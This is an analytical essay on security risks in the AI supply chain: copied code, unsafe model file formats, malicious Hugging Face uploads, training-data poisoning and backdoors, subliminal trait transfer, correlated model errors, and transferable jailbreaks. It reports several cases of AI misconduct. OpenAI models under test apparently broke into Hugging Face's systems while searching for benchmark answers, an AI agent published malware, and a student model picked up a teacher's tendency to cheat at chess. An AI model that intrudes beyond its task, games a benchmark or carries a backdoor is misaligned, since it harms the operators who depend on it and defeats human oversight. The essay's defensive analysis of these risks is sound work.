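Programmers often copy code from one open-source project into another instead of adding a dependency. Any flaw in the code is copied too, and no list of packages shows the connection. The security company Oligo documented one case in *ShadowMQ* (2025).

Software that runs large models often divides the work among several programs that send each other messages. In 2024 Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack unpacked these messages with a Python feature that can also run instructions hidden in them. An attacker who could reach the receiving program over a network could therefore take control of it. Meta fixed this in October 2024 by switching to a format that can hold only data.

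A year later Oligo reported the same unsafe pattern in vLLM and SGLang, two of the most widely used systems for running open-weight models, and in software from Nvidia, Microsoft and the start-up Modular. SGLang's developers had noted in their file that they adapted it from vLLM. Nvidia and Modular had fixed their versions by the time Oligo published, and vLLM had moved to a new design by default. SGLang's fix was incomplete, and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

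Oligo had found weaknesses but no evidence that criminals had used them, and an operator who kept the message channel off the open network was much safer. But a company that ran vLLM with SGLang as its backup could have had the same flaw in both. Because the projects had copied the code, each team had to find and fix the flaw in its own version. If they had all used one shared package, a single fix would have reached them with the next update. One advantage of copying is that a malicious update to the original doesn't change the copies.

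### Many readers, few maintainers

Supporters of open source argue that when anyone can read the code, somebody will notice its flaws. Somebody did notice ShadowMQ, although the pattern had by then spread through several projects. Public code helps less against malicious releases. The malicious code in March was never in LiteLLM's public repository, so reading the repository would not have revealed it. The October malware was compiled into a form that computers could run but people couldn't easily read.

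Openness helped much more once someone had warned of a problem. Thirteen users reported the March release to PyPI, and outside experts quickly worked out what the malware did. The attackers seem to have tried to prevent this. According to FutureSearch, the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public discussion, and hundreds of bots flooded it with messages. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the account.

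Anyone can read the code of a free software project, but often one or two developers make most of the changes. *Census III of Free and Open Source Software* (Nagle and colleagues, 2024) examined some of the most widely used projects. In 17 per cent of them, a single developer made more than 80 per cent of a year's changes, and in 40 per cent, one or two developers did. These were not specifically AI projects, but AI systems rely on much of the same general-purpose software.

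Attackers can exploit a maintainer's lack of help. XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, had one overworked maintainer, who gradually handed responsibility to a volunteer called "Jia Tan". In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a backdoor that could have given its owner access to a large number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks later because logins were taking half a second too long. He could trace the cause because the source code was public, but he was lucky that the backdoor caused a noticeable delay.

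PyPI is also understaffed. It receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and an outside fund, Alpha-Omega, supports the posts of its two security specialists. PyPI took 1 hour and 12 minutes to block LiteLLM after the first report in March. When the same campaign hit another package, Telnyx, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block, but this took 1 hour and 57 minutes. Automatic blocking saves staff time, but it only happens once enough people have reported the problem.

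Ordinary faults can last much longer than malware. For six days in July 2026, a change in LiteLLM stopped some users of Anthropic's coding tool from reusing earlier work. The answers were still correct, but daily spending doubled or tripled for the customers who reported the problem. In September, LiteLLM fixed a memory fault in its next version but not in the one it was about to declare stable. Four days later, a customer's servers began crashing, and it took LiteLLM two more days to add the fix to the stable version.

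Closed software can have the same problems. CrowdStrike had paid staff and paying customers, but it still sent out a file that crashed its customers' computers. Users of an open-source project can repair the code themselves or pay someone else to, but few do, because shared tools appeal to them partly because other people maintain them. Open review helps people find old flaws and investigate attacks, but it is a poor substitute for maintainers who have time to check releases and cancel exposed keys.

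PyPI recommends that users set a "cooldown", which makes the installer ignore versions less than, for example, three days old. This would have kept out all the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI blocked within hours. It can also delay urgent security fixes, although some tools make an exception for those. A cooldown also relies on somebody examining new releases during the wait. Security researchers regularly scan PyPI for malware, but the first report of the LiteLLM malware in March came from a company that had already installed it.

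## Public repositories of models and datasets

The company Hugging Face hosts open-weight models for public download, much as PyPI hosts Python packages. Anyone can publish a model, a dataset or a small web application called a Space. Each has its own repository, a folder that keeps a history of changes. To use a model, a programmer usually writes its name into a program, which downloads the files from Hugging Face when it first runs.

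Hugging Face held 2.96 million public models in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, along with a million datasets and 1.44 million Spaces, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. Nobody has measured what share of open-weight AI passes through it, and people can also get models elsewhere, such as from the library of Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calls Hugging Face the primary global platform for open-weight models, and researchers studying which of these models people use, such as Lambert and Brand (2026), rely heavily on its download counts. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, ties the main repository of open models to the leading designer of AI chips.

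### A few models get most of the downloads

Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, analysed the company's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They took the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks, which gave only 2,875 different models because many stayed on the list for months. These made up about 0.15 per cent of the models on the site and accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. A later review by Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6 per cent to 200 models. Longpre and colleagues explain how they chose their sample, so this is probably a misreading of their study.

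Download figures also depend on what counts as a download. A small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which helps programs search text by meaning, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, according to theCUBE Research. Yet Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion for all models in five years. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the public counter records every request for certain files, including requests that check a file without fetching it. Longpre and colleagues counted each user once a day per model. Their figures are better for estimating how many people use a model, while the public counts show how often programs contact Hugging Face.

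The development of open models is less concentrated than their distribution. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, the most downloaded account had 16.4 per cent of downloads, DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent, and no other account had more than 5.4 per cent. The shares of the top ten imply an effective number of suppliers of between 18 and 22. A company can choose among many developers of open models and still depend on one repository to deliver them.

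lmstudio-community, the account with 16.4 per cent, repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers rather than training its own from scratch. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. Someone who thinks they are running a well-known company's model may be running a copy that a third party converted, so they have to trust that party too.

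### How opening a model can run a program

Pickle, Python's traditional format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, such as "make a list" or "add this number to it". Complicated objects need more than that, so an instruction can also call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add an instruction that downloads and starts another program. Anyone who opens a model saved this way then runs the attacker's program, and the model may work normally afterwards. The ShadowMQ flaw came from the same feature of Python.

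Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle, which runs code by design. A safetensors file begins with a list of the size and position of each block of the model's weights, and the rest is raw numbers. The software that opens the file copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file, so an attacker would need to find a bug in that software to run their own code.

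| What the user downloads | What it contains | When it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Instructions for rebuilding the weights | On opening |
| Safetensors file | A list of contents and raw numbers | Only through a bug in the loader |
| GGUF file | Raw numbers, settings and a chat template | If someone acts on what the template makes the model write |
| Model with its own Python files | Weights in any format, plus a program | On loading, if the user allows the program to run |

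Models with an unusual design often come with their own Python files because standard software can't run them. The user has to switch on an option to trust these files, and after that a safe format for the weights offers no protection. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that worked this way. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the agent tested the first one on its own machine and published its own secrets. Five hours later the agent published another model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

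GGUF is a popular file format for running models on laptops. A GGUF file can include a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the format the model requires. Someone who alters the template can manipulate the model's output without changing the weights. The output does no damage by itself, but a user may copy a harmful command from it, and an AI coding agent may run one without asking for approval.

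### Why unsafe files persist

Converting a model to safetensors doesn't remove the old file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) examined repositories that had used Hugging Face's automatic converter and found that 394 (98.7 per cent) had kept the old version. This keeps older programs working, but any program that requests the old file still gets it. The converter was itself vulnerable because it had to open each pickle file to convert it. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious file could take over the service.

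*PickleBall* (2025) found that 21 per cent of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month offered their model only as a pickle file. These included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. Pickle files are less common among newer models. *DITTO* (2026) studied 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3 per cent of them. The improvement is probably larger than the difference between the two figures, because *DITTO* also counted repositories that offered a safe version alongside the pickle file.

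People keep using old models for a long time. None of the 25 most downloaded models of early 2026 came out that year, according to theCUBE Research, so it will take years for most users to benefit from better habits among today's developers.

Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels them. Of the 8,859 files in the *DITTO* study that had a result, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The "caution" label applies to about a third of the files, so it doesn't help a programmer much. One model labelled "unsafe" was still getting about 600,000 downloads a month.

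### Malicious models and merely dangerous ones

In February 2024, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers disclosed that roughly 100 models on Hugging Face contained code that would run on any machine that loaded them. This was how many developers first learned that a model could carry malware. Later attackers have relied more on disguise. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a repository that used OpenAI's name and became popular before anyone checked it. In October 2026, Antipov reported on the Russian site SecurityLab that attackers were impersonating models such as Alibaba's Qwen2 on a large scale to make victims' computers mine cryptocurrency, and that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

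Such attacks still seem to be rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, all with GGUF files. Together they had 2,428 downloads. Two had a Windows remote-control program hidden behind the weights and a template that made the model begin each reply with a command to start the program. The other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

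The number of victims is probably much lower than the 2,428 downloads. Two of the models account for 1,946 of them, and the template that starts their hidden program was added only on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Anyone who downloaded those models earlier had the malware on their disk but nothing to start it. The scan would miss malicious models that Hugging Face had already removed and tricks that the researcher didn't know to look for.

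Far more models are dangerous but not known to be malicious. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started from 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The company flags files that can run code when opened, models with suspicious additions to their structure, and models that can perform unsafe operations while running. The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name and used Hugging Face's records to find Spaces that used the model and other models adapted from it.

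| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Models adapted from them | 136 | 419 models |
| Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Hugging Face made the most frequently mentioned model for use in automatic tests, so we can learn little from it about real products. A better example is a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. Protect AI flagged it because opening its pickle file could run code. It has over 655,000 downloads, and its name appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Other people have adapted it into 24 new models, only four of which use safetensors. Nguyen and colleagues report no attack through this model, but they show how many projects an attack could reach.

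The researchers also examined how developers used the flagged models, because a program can name a model without opening its file unsafely. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, left out tests, and replaced the name of every flagged model with the same marker. One program then turned each file into a graph showing where the marker's value went, and another searched the graphs for recurring patterns. None of these patterns included a check of where a model came from or whether anyone had altered it.

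They then looked for cases where a program loaded a model in a way that matched the danger Protect AI had flagged, and found 553. In 533 of these, the program opened a file that could run code. About half of the 533 used a function with no safeguard, and the rest left an available safeguard unused or turned it off.

These results probably overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers deleted nearly all text values to simplify the graphs. Developers pin a model by writing the identifier of an exact version as text, so the method could have missed that precaution. The researchers also counted programs that simply didn't mention PyTorch's safeguard. PyTorch has applied it by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, so some of these programs would be safe with an up-to-date version of PyTorch.

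However, the search covered only public code and exact names, so it would have missed private products and programs that read the model's name from a separate settings file. The most convincing finding is that warnings don't reach developers who already use the model. Protect AI's flag appears on the model's page, which a developer who copied the name two years ago has no reason to revisit.

### The intrusion of July 2026

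Hugging Face's own computers also have to open files from strangers, for example to show visitors a preview of a dataset. In July 2026 an intruder broke in through such a file. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an uploaded dataset exploited two weaknesses. One let a dataset supply its own loading program, and the other let text in a configuration file run as code. The intruder could then run programs on a machine that processed datasets.

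From there the intruder gained control of the underlying server and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. Over a weekend it used these credentials to move into several other internal clusters. An AI agent system carried out the whole attack, and the log contains more than 17,000 actions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models under test, which were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym.

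Hugging Face detected the attack when a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts linked several of them. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the events from the log. The agents used an open-weight model on the company's own machines because commercial models had refused the work. Hugging Face closed both routes into its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers, and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the response that weekend was slower.

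The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, and said it had verified that its software packages and container images were clean. The claim about packages and images is stronger, because a company can compare a package with a known good copy, while a lack of evidence depends on how complete the logs are. Dubach similarly points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder may have had the access to publish an unauthorised package even though none went out.

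An intruder who could change public files and wanted to spread malware might have done far more harm. The search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 receives about 300,000 requests an hour. If someone had replaced its files for two and a half hours, about as long as the malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI in March, programs would have made some 760,000 requests. Many requests are repeats, so the number of affected computers would have been much smaller, though how much smaller is unknown. Programs that had pinned an earlier version and kept a copy would have been safe.

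The damage would also have depended on the type of file. A malicious pickle file could have taken over every machine that opened it without a safeguard. A malicious safetensors file could only have changed the model's answers, for instance so that a company's search tool never found certain documents, which would have been less dramatic but harder to notice. An altered dataset would have done nothing until someone trained a model on it.

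### One store to guard

Having nearly everything in one place makes it much easier to look for malware. One researcher could check every public model on Hugging Face, and removing a model there stops new downloads from the site for everyone. But when Hugging Face disabled the five models found in November, a copy of one was still available on Ollama. If open models were spread over 50 websites, somebody would have to find and report each copy, and some of the sites would have no security staff.

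Even a good scanner mostly flags harmless models when malicious ones are so rare. Suppose that 100 of 3.27 million models are malicious, and that a scanner catches 99 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 99 malicious models and about 32,700 harmless ones, so a flagged model has only a 0.3 per cent chance of being malicious. Hugging Face can't delete 33,000 models on that basis, and users soon learn to ignore the warnings. People still have to examine the suspicious files, and their decisions aren't always consistent. Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while leaving many others online.

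The danger of a central target is also real. In 2024 an intruder got into the Spaces platform. Hugging Face suspected that the intruder had reached some of the secrets users store there, so it cancelled access tokens, Dataconomy (2024) reported. The July intrusion was the second serious one in just over two years. Processing uploads centrally can give attackers a way in, as it did with the safetensors converter and again with datasets in July. Every service that opens files for users, including a malware scanner, gives attackers another program to target.

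For most users, a central repository like Hugging Face is probably still safer than many small ones. Fake and malicious uploads appear repeatedly, but Hugging Face has usually removed them within days. Nobody is known to have altered its popular models from the inside. But that record is weak evidence about the risk of such tampering, which would be rare but could affect a large part of the industry at once.

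Hugging Face could reduce the danger and still scan files centrally by separating the machines that open strangers' files from the systems that store and publish models. Those machines don't need credentials for the other systems, and the separation would have left the July intruder with much less to steal. Users who keep their own copy of an exact version can work through an outage or an attack on the site. But if Hugging Face later finds malware in that version, deleting it from the site won't remove it from their computers.

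## Flaws shared by many models

A repository can scan an uploaded model for malicious code, but a model can also have flaws in what it has learned, spread across billions of weights. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can work out what a trained model does by reading it, as people can with an ordinary program. A company that adapts a base model to its own task therefore starts with whatever flaws the base has, known or unknown.

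Two models can share a flaw because they come from the same base model or were trained on the same dataset. Models built separately by different companies can also share a flaw because they turned out alike. Good records of where models came from would reveal a common origin, but finding out whether unrelated models make the same mistakes requires testing them side by side.

Some image generators inherited a flaw from LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it, or about one image in five million. Stable Diffusion had been trained on LAION-5B, and many other image generators were built on Stable Diffusion. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list them all. Cleaning the dataset can protect models trained later, but it doesn't change the ones people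 have already downloaded.

### How much poison it takes

LAION-5B's creators gathered the dataset automatically from the web, so flawed material could get in without an attacker. An attacker could also plant material on the web for such datasets to pick up, which is called data poisoning. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

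Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, it learns from smaller, more carefully chosen data to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, often 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would need roughly 155,000 documents of average length, and more for larger models.

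Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

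One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their percentage when they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, this time teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger.

The researchers chose gibberish and language switching because both are easy to measure during pretraining. A model that suddenly produces nonsense is a nuisance, but its users will notice. They tested a more harmful backdoor only in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again determined the result, even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker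 would need to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which developers usually collect privately or buy from contractors.

The experiment also left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and its largest model was much smaller than today's leading models. The results show that a growing dataset doesn't necessarily dilute an attack, but not that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot do something dangerous.

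### Backdoors that survive further training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on data that included poisoned documents, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the agent came across a file path containing a certain company's name, the backdoor made it download and run an attacker's program. Such a trigger could single out one company among all those using the same base model, because the trigger would occur naturally on that company's computers.

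When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of test requests. The figures for the two smaller models were 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. The success rate for a single try could be much lower, since an 8 per cent chance on each try gives about a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in 32. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the command. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability, so a customer who ran only those tests would have found nothing wrong.

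That attack took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the largest model ran the command for 1.4 per cent of requests, again counting a request if any of 32 tries succeeded. The same trigger had worked for about 20 per cent of requests with 500,000 documents. Planting a harmful action therefore seems to take far more poisoned documents than planting gibberish, at least in models this small. The 1.4 per cent figure comes from a single training run.

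Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend after fine-tuning. Poisoned comments in public discussions made models favour one named thing over another. Fine-tuning left about 40 per cent of this effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15 per cent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The studies may disagree because they planted different behaviours. A general preference affects many ordinary answers, so ordinary training can correct it. But clean training data is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on it would not directly correct the hidden behaviour, although the changes to the weights may incidentally weaken that behaviour.

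Results conflict on whether preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, disables backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), preference training on clean data switched off a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, it reduced the backdoor's success rate in the largest model only from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent.

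Companies that adapt a poisoned model may not remove its backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. After researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of the articles correctly, almost the same as a clean one. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that controls robots. Its creators designed it to survive fine-tuning, as a serious attacker probably would. After fine-tuning on clean data, it still worked in 79.8 per cent of trials on real-world tasks, compared with 36.6 per cent for an earlier method.

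*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning greatly weakened backdoors in agents that write software. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, could then preserve what remained and sometimes strengthened it. How much survived fine-tuning depended partly on the backdoor's initial strength and partly on whether the changes needed for the clean task happened to counteract it. A company that adapts a model can choose its own data, but it usually doesn't know the backdoor's trigger or strength, so it can't tell whether its training has removed the danger.

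Converting a model file to a safe format can remove malicious code, but a learned backdoor stays in the weights. Scanning the weights for backdoors is a separate and harder task.

### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a preference to another through data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", built from the same base model, on those lists. Afterwards the student also preferred owls.

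Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting with the same weights. Suppose training gives the teacher a preference for owls. This training changes many weights slightly, which also changes how likely the teacher is to write one number rather than another. Training the student on the teacher's lists of numbers adjusts the student's weights to match those probabilities. Because the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, the adjustments tend to resemble those that gave the teacher its preference. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to a model in Alibaba's Qwen family.

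Later experiments suggest that a common base makes transfer much stronger but isn't always necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on one another's number lists. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the models had started with different random weights and seen their training data in a different order, 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point.

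*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison with larger models. After training on one million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, while a Llama student trained on the same lists did so in only a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

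Dubiński and colleagues transferred more worrying traits than a fondness for owls between models with the same base. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number lists, the student answered in French for 23.5 per cent of such requests and never for requests with a man's name. In another experiment, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, up from 10.9 per cent before training.

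Both students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens as well as from the numbers it wrote. A published text dataset doesn't normally contain these probabilities, so the results are most relevant to companies that train one model to imitate another. The researchers also transferred the French backdoor with number lists alone, but they used 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000.

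The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, though Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a small model trained this way. Subliminal learning is real, but researchers can't yet predict well when it will occur.

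This matters to AI supply chains because developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. A buyer can check such a dataset for insults, malware or false statements, but the text in these experiments contained nothing suspicious. Knowing which model wrote the data, and whether that model was built on the same base model as the buyer's own, would be more useful.

### Separate models with similar mistakes

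Suppose that a hospital asks three AI models whether a scan report mentions a tumour, and accepts the answer that at least two of them give. Each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. If all three models are always wrong about the same reports, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the hospital has paid for two extra models without any benefit.

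*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions on another, which had more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

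Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same underlying design. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. A buyer who chooses the two most accurate models may therefore get less diversity than one who chooses two less accurate ones.

This evidence calls for some caution because models could share errors more often than chance would predict without any deeper similarity. A wrong option may be so tempting that models with little in common both choose it. If the official answer is itself wrong, two models that answer correctly will count as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with the best models.

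It is also hard to tell from outside whether two models are separate. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting the two models. Agreement that high makes an undisclosed connection seem likely, but it doesn't prove one. Separate developers can also make their models more alike by training on the same web text or on the output of each other's models.

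Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel gains from having more models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers to 1,000 such questions with the majority opinion of 100 people, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the models' errors. A standard formula then gives the panel's effective number of independent votes:

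9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Like the effective number of suppliers, this figure measures the variety left after accounting for overlap. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

Many of these sentences are ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable. But the models also all tended to report contradictions too readily, which accounted for about half of the mistaken votes on the questions that all nine got wrong.

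Taking a vote among several models often did worse than relying on the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found the same. When models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

| Test | Models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
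| Relations between sentences, first set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Relations between sentences, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |

The comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results. A hospital choosing in advance might pick a weaker model, and a panel would protect it from that mistake. But adding weaker models that make the same errors isn't a reliable way to improve on a good one.

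### When every model is wrong

Correlations between pairs of models don't show how often a whole group will fail. If two models are each wrong a fraction p of the time and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong a fraction

p² + ρp(1 − p)

of the time. For the hospital's models, with p at 10 per cent and Kohli's correlation of 0.391, each pair is wrong together about 4.5 per cent of the time. If the third model is also wrong on every one of those occasions, the majority is wrong 4.5 per cent of the time. If the third model is always right when the other two fail, there are three separate pairs that can outvote it, and the majority is wrong about 13.5 per cent of the time. The panel is then worse than a single model, even though the correlations are the same in both cases.

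*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model fails on the same problem. Of 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. No system that only chooses among these models' answers can solve those 17 problems.

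With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 per cent. The strongest models can now solve far harder mathematics, so some of the 17 may be due to mistakes in the official answers or the automatic marking. Chen had already found that an earlier marking program wrongly penalised models that gave long answers.

Companies also use one model to check another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, reading each model's judgement from both its internal activity and its written answers. In one set of internal readings, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9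 per cent. With another way of reading the judgements, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

The formula above shows why a lower correlation may help so little. Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, 9.8 per cent of false claims get past both models. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15 per cent lowers the share to 6.8 per cent. A checker from another company may therefore be a poor choice if it is less accurate.

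Gorbett and colleagues found a way to catch some of these errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But if both confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are both right.

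### Attacks that work on several models

The same attack may also work on similar models. The best-known early demonstration is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. They searched automatically for strings of seemingly meaningless text that made small open-weight models answer harmful requests. They then added these strings to requests to commercial models, whose weights they had never seen. By trying several strings, they got GPT-3.5 to give harmful answers to about 87 per cent of test requests, GPT-4 to 47 per cent, and Claude 2 to only 2 per cent.

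An open-weight model lets an attacker practise in private, with no provider to notice thousands of failed attempts. The models in the experiment came from different developers, but one of them, Vicuna, had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain why the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models.

All these models are now obsolete, and commercial chatbots today often have safeguards outside the model. A separate program called a classifier may check the user's request, the model's answer or both. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, classifiers reduced the success rate of thousands of computer-generated attacks on one of its models from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The test covered attacks in general, so it doesn't show how often attacks copied from another model still succeed.

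Safeguards outside the model make copied attacks harder. A string that works on an open-weight model also has to get past the provider's classifier, which the attacker probably can't download. Without a copy, the attacker has to practise on the provider's service, where staff may notice the attempts and close the account. When the provider improves its classifier, the change can protect all its customers at once. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers get none of these protections unless they add a classifier themselves. If many of them choose the same free classifier, an attack that gets past it could work against all of them.

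### From the laboratory to everyday use

Two models that give the same wrong answer in a test may fail at different times in use. Researchers ask every model the same question, but a bank's chatbot and a hospital's get different questions, follow different instructions and search different documents. A shared weakness would normally cause scattered errors. For many systems to fail together, they all have to receive the same difficult input, such as a published attack or a fraudulent invoice sent to thousands of companies.

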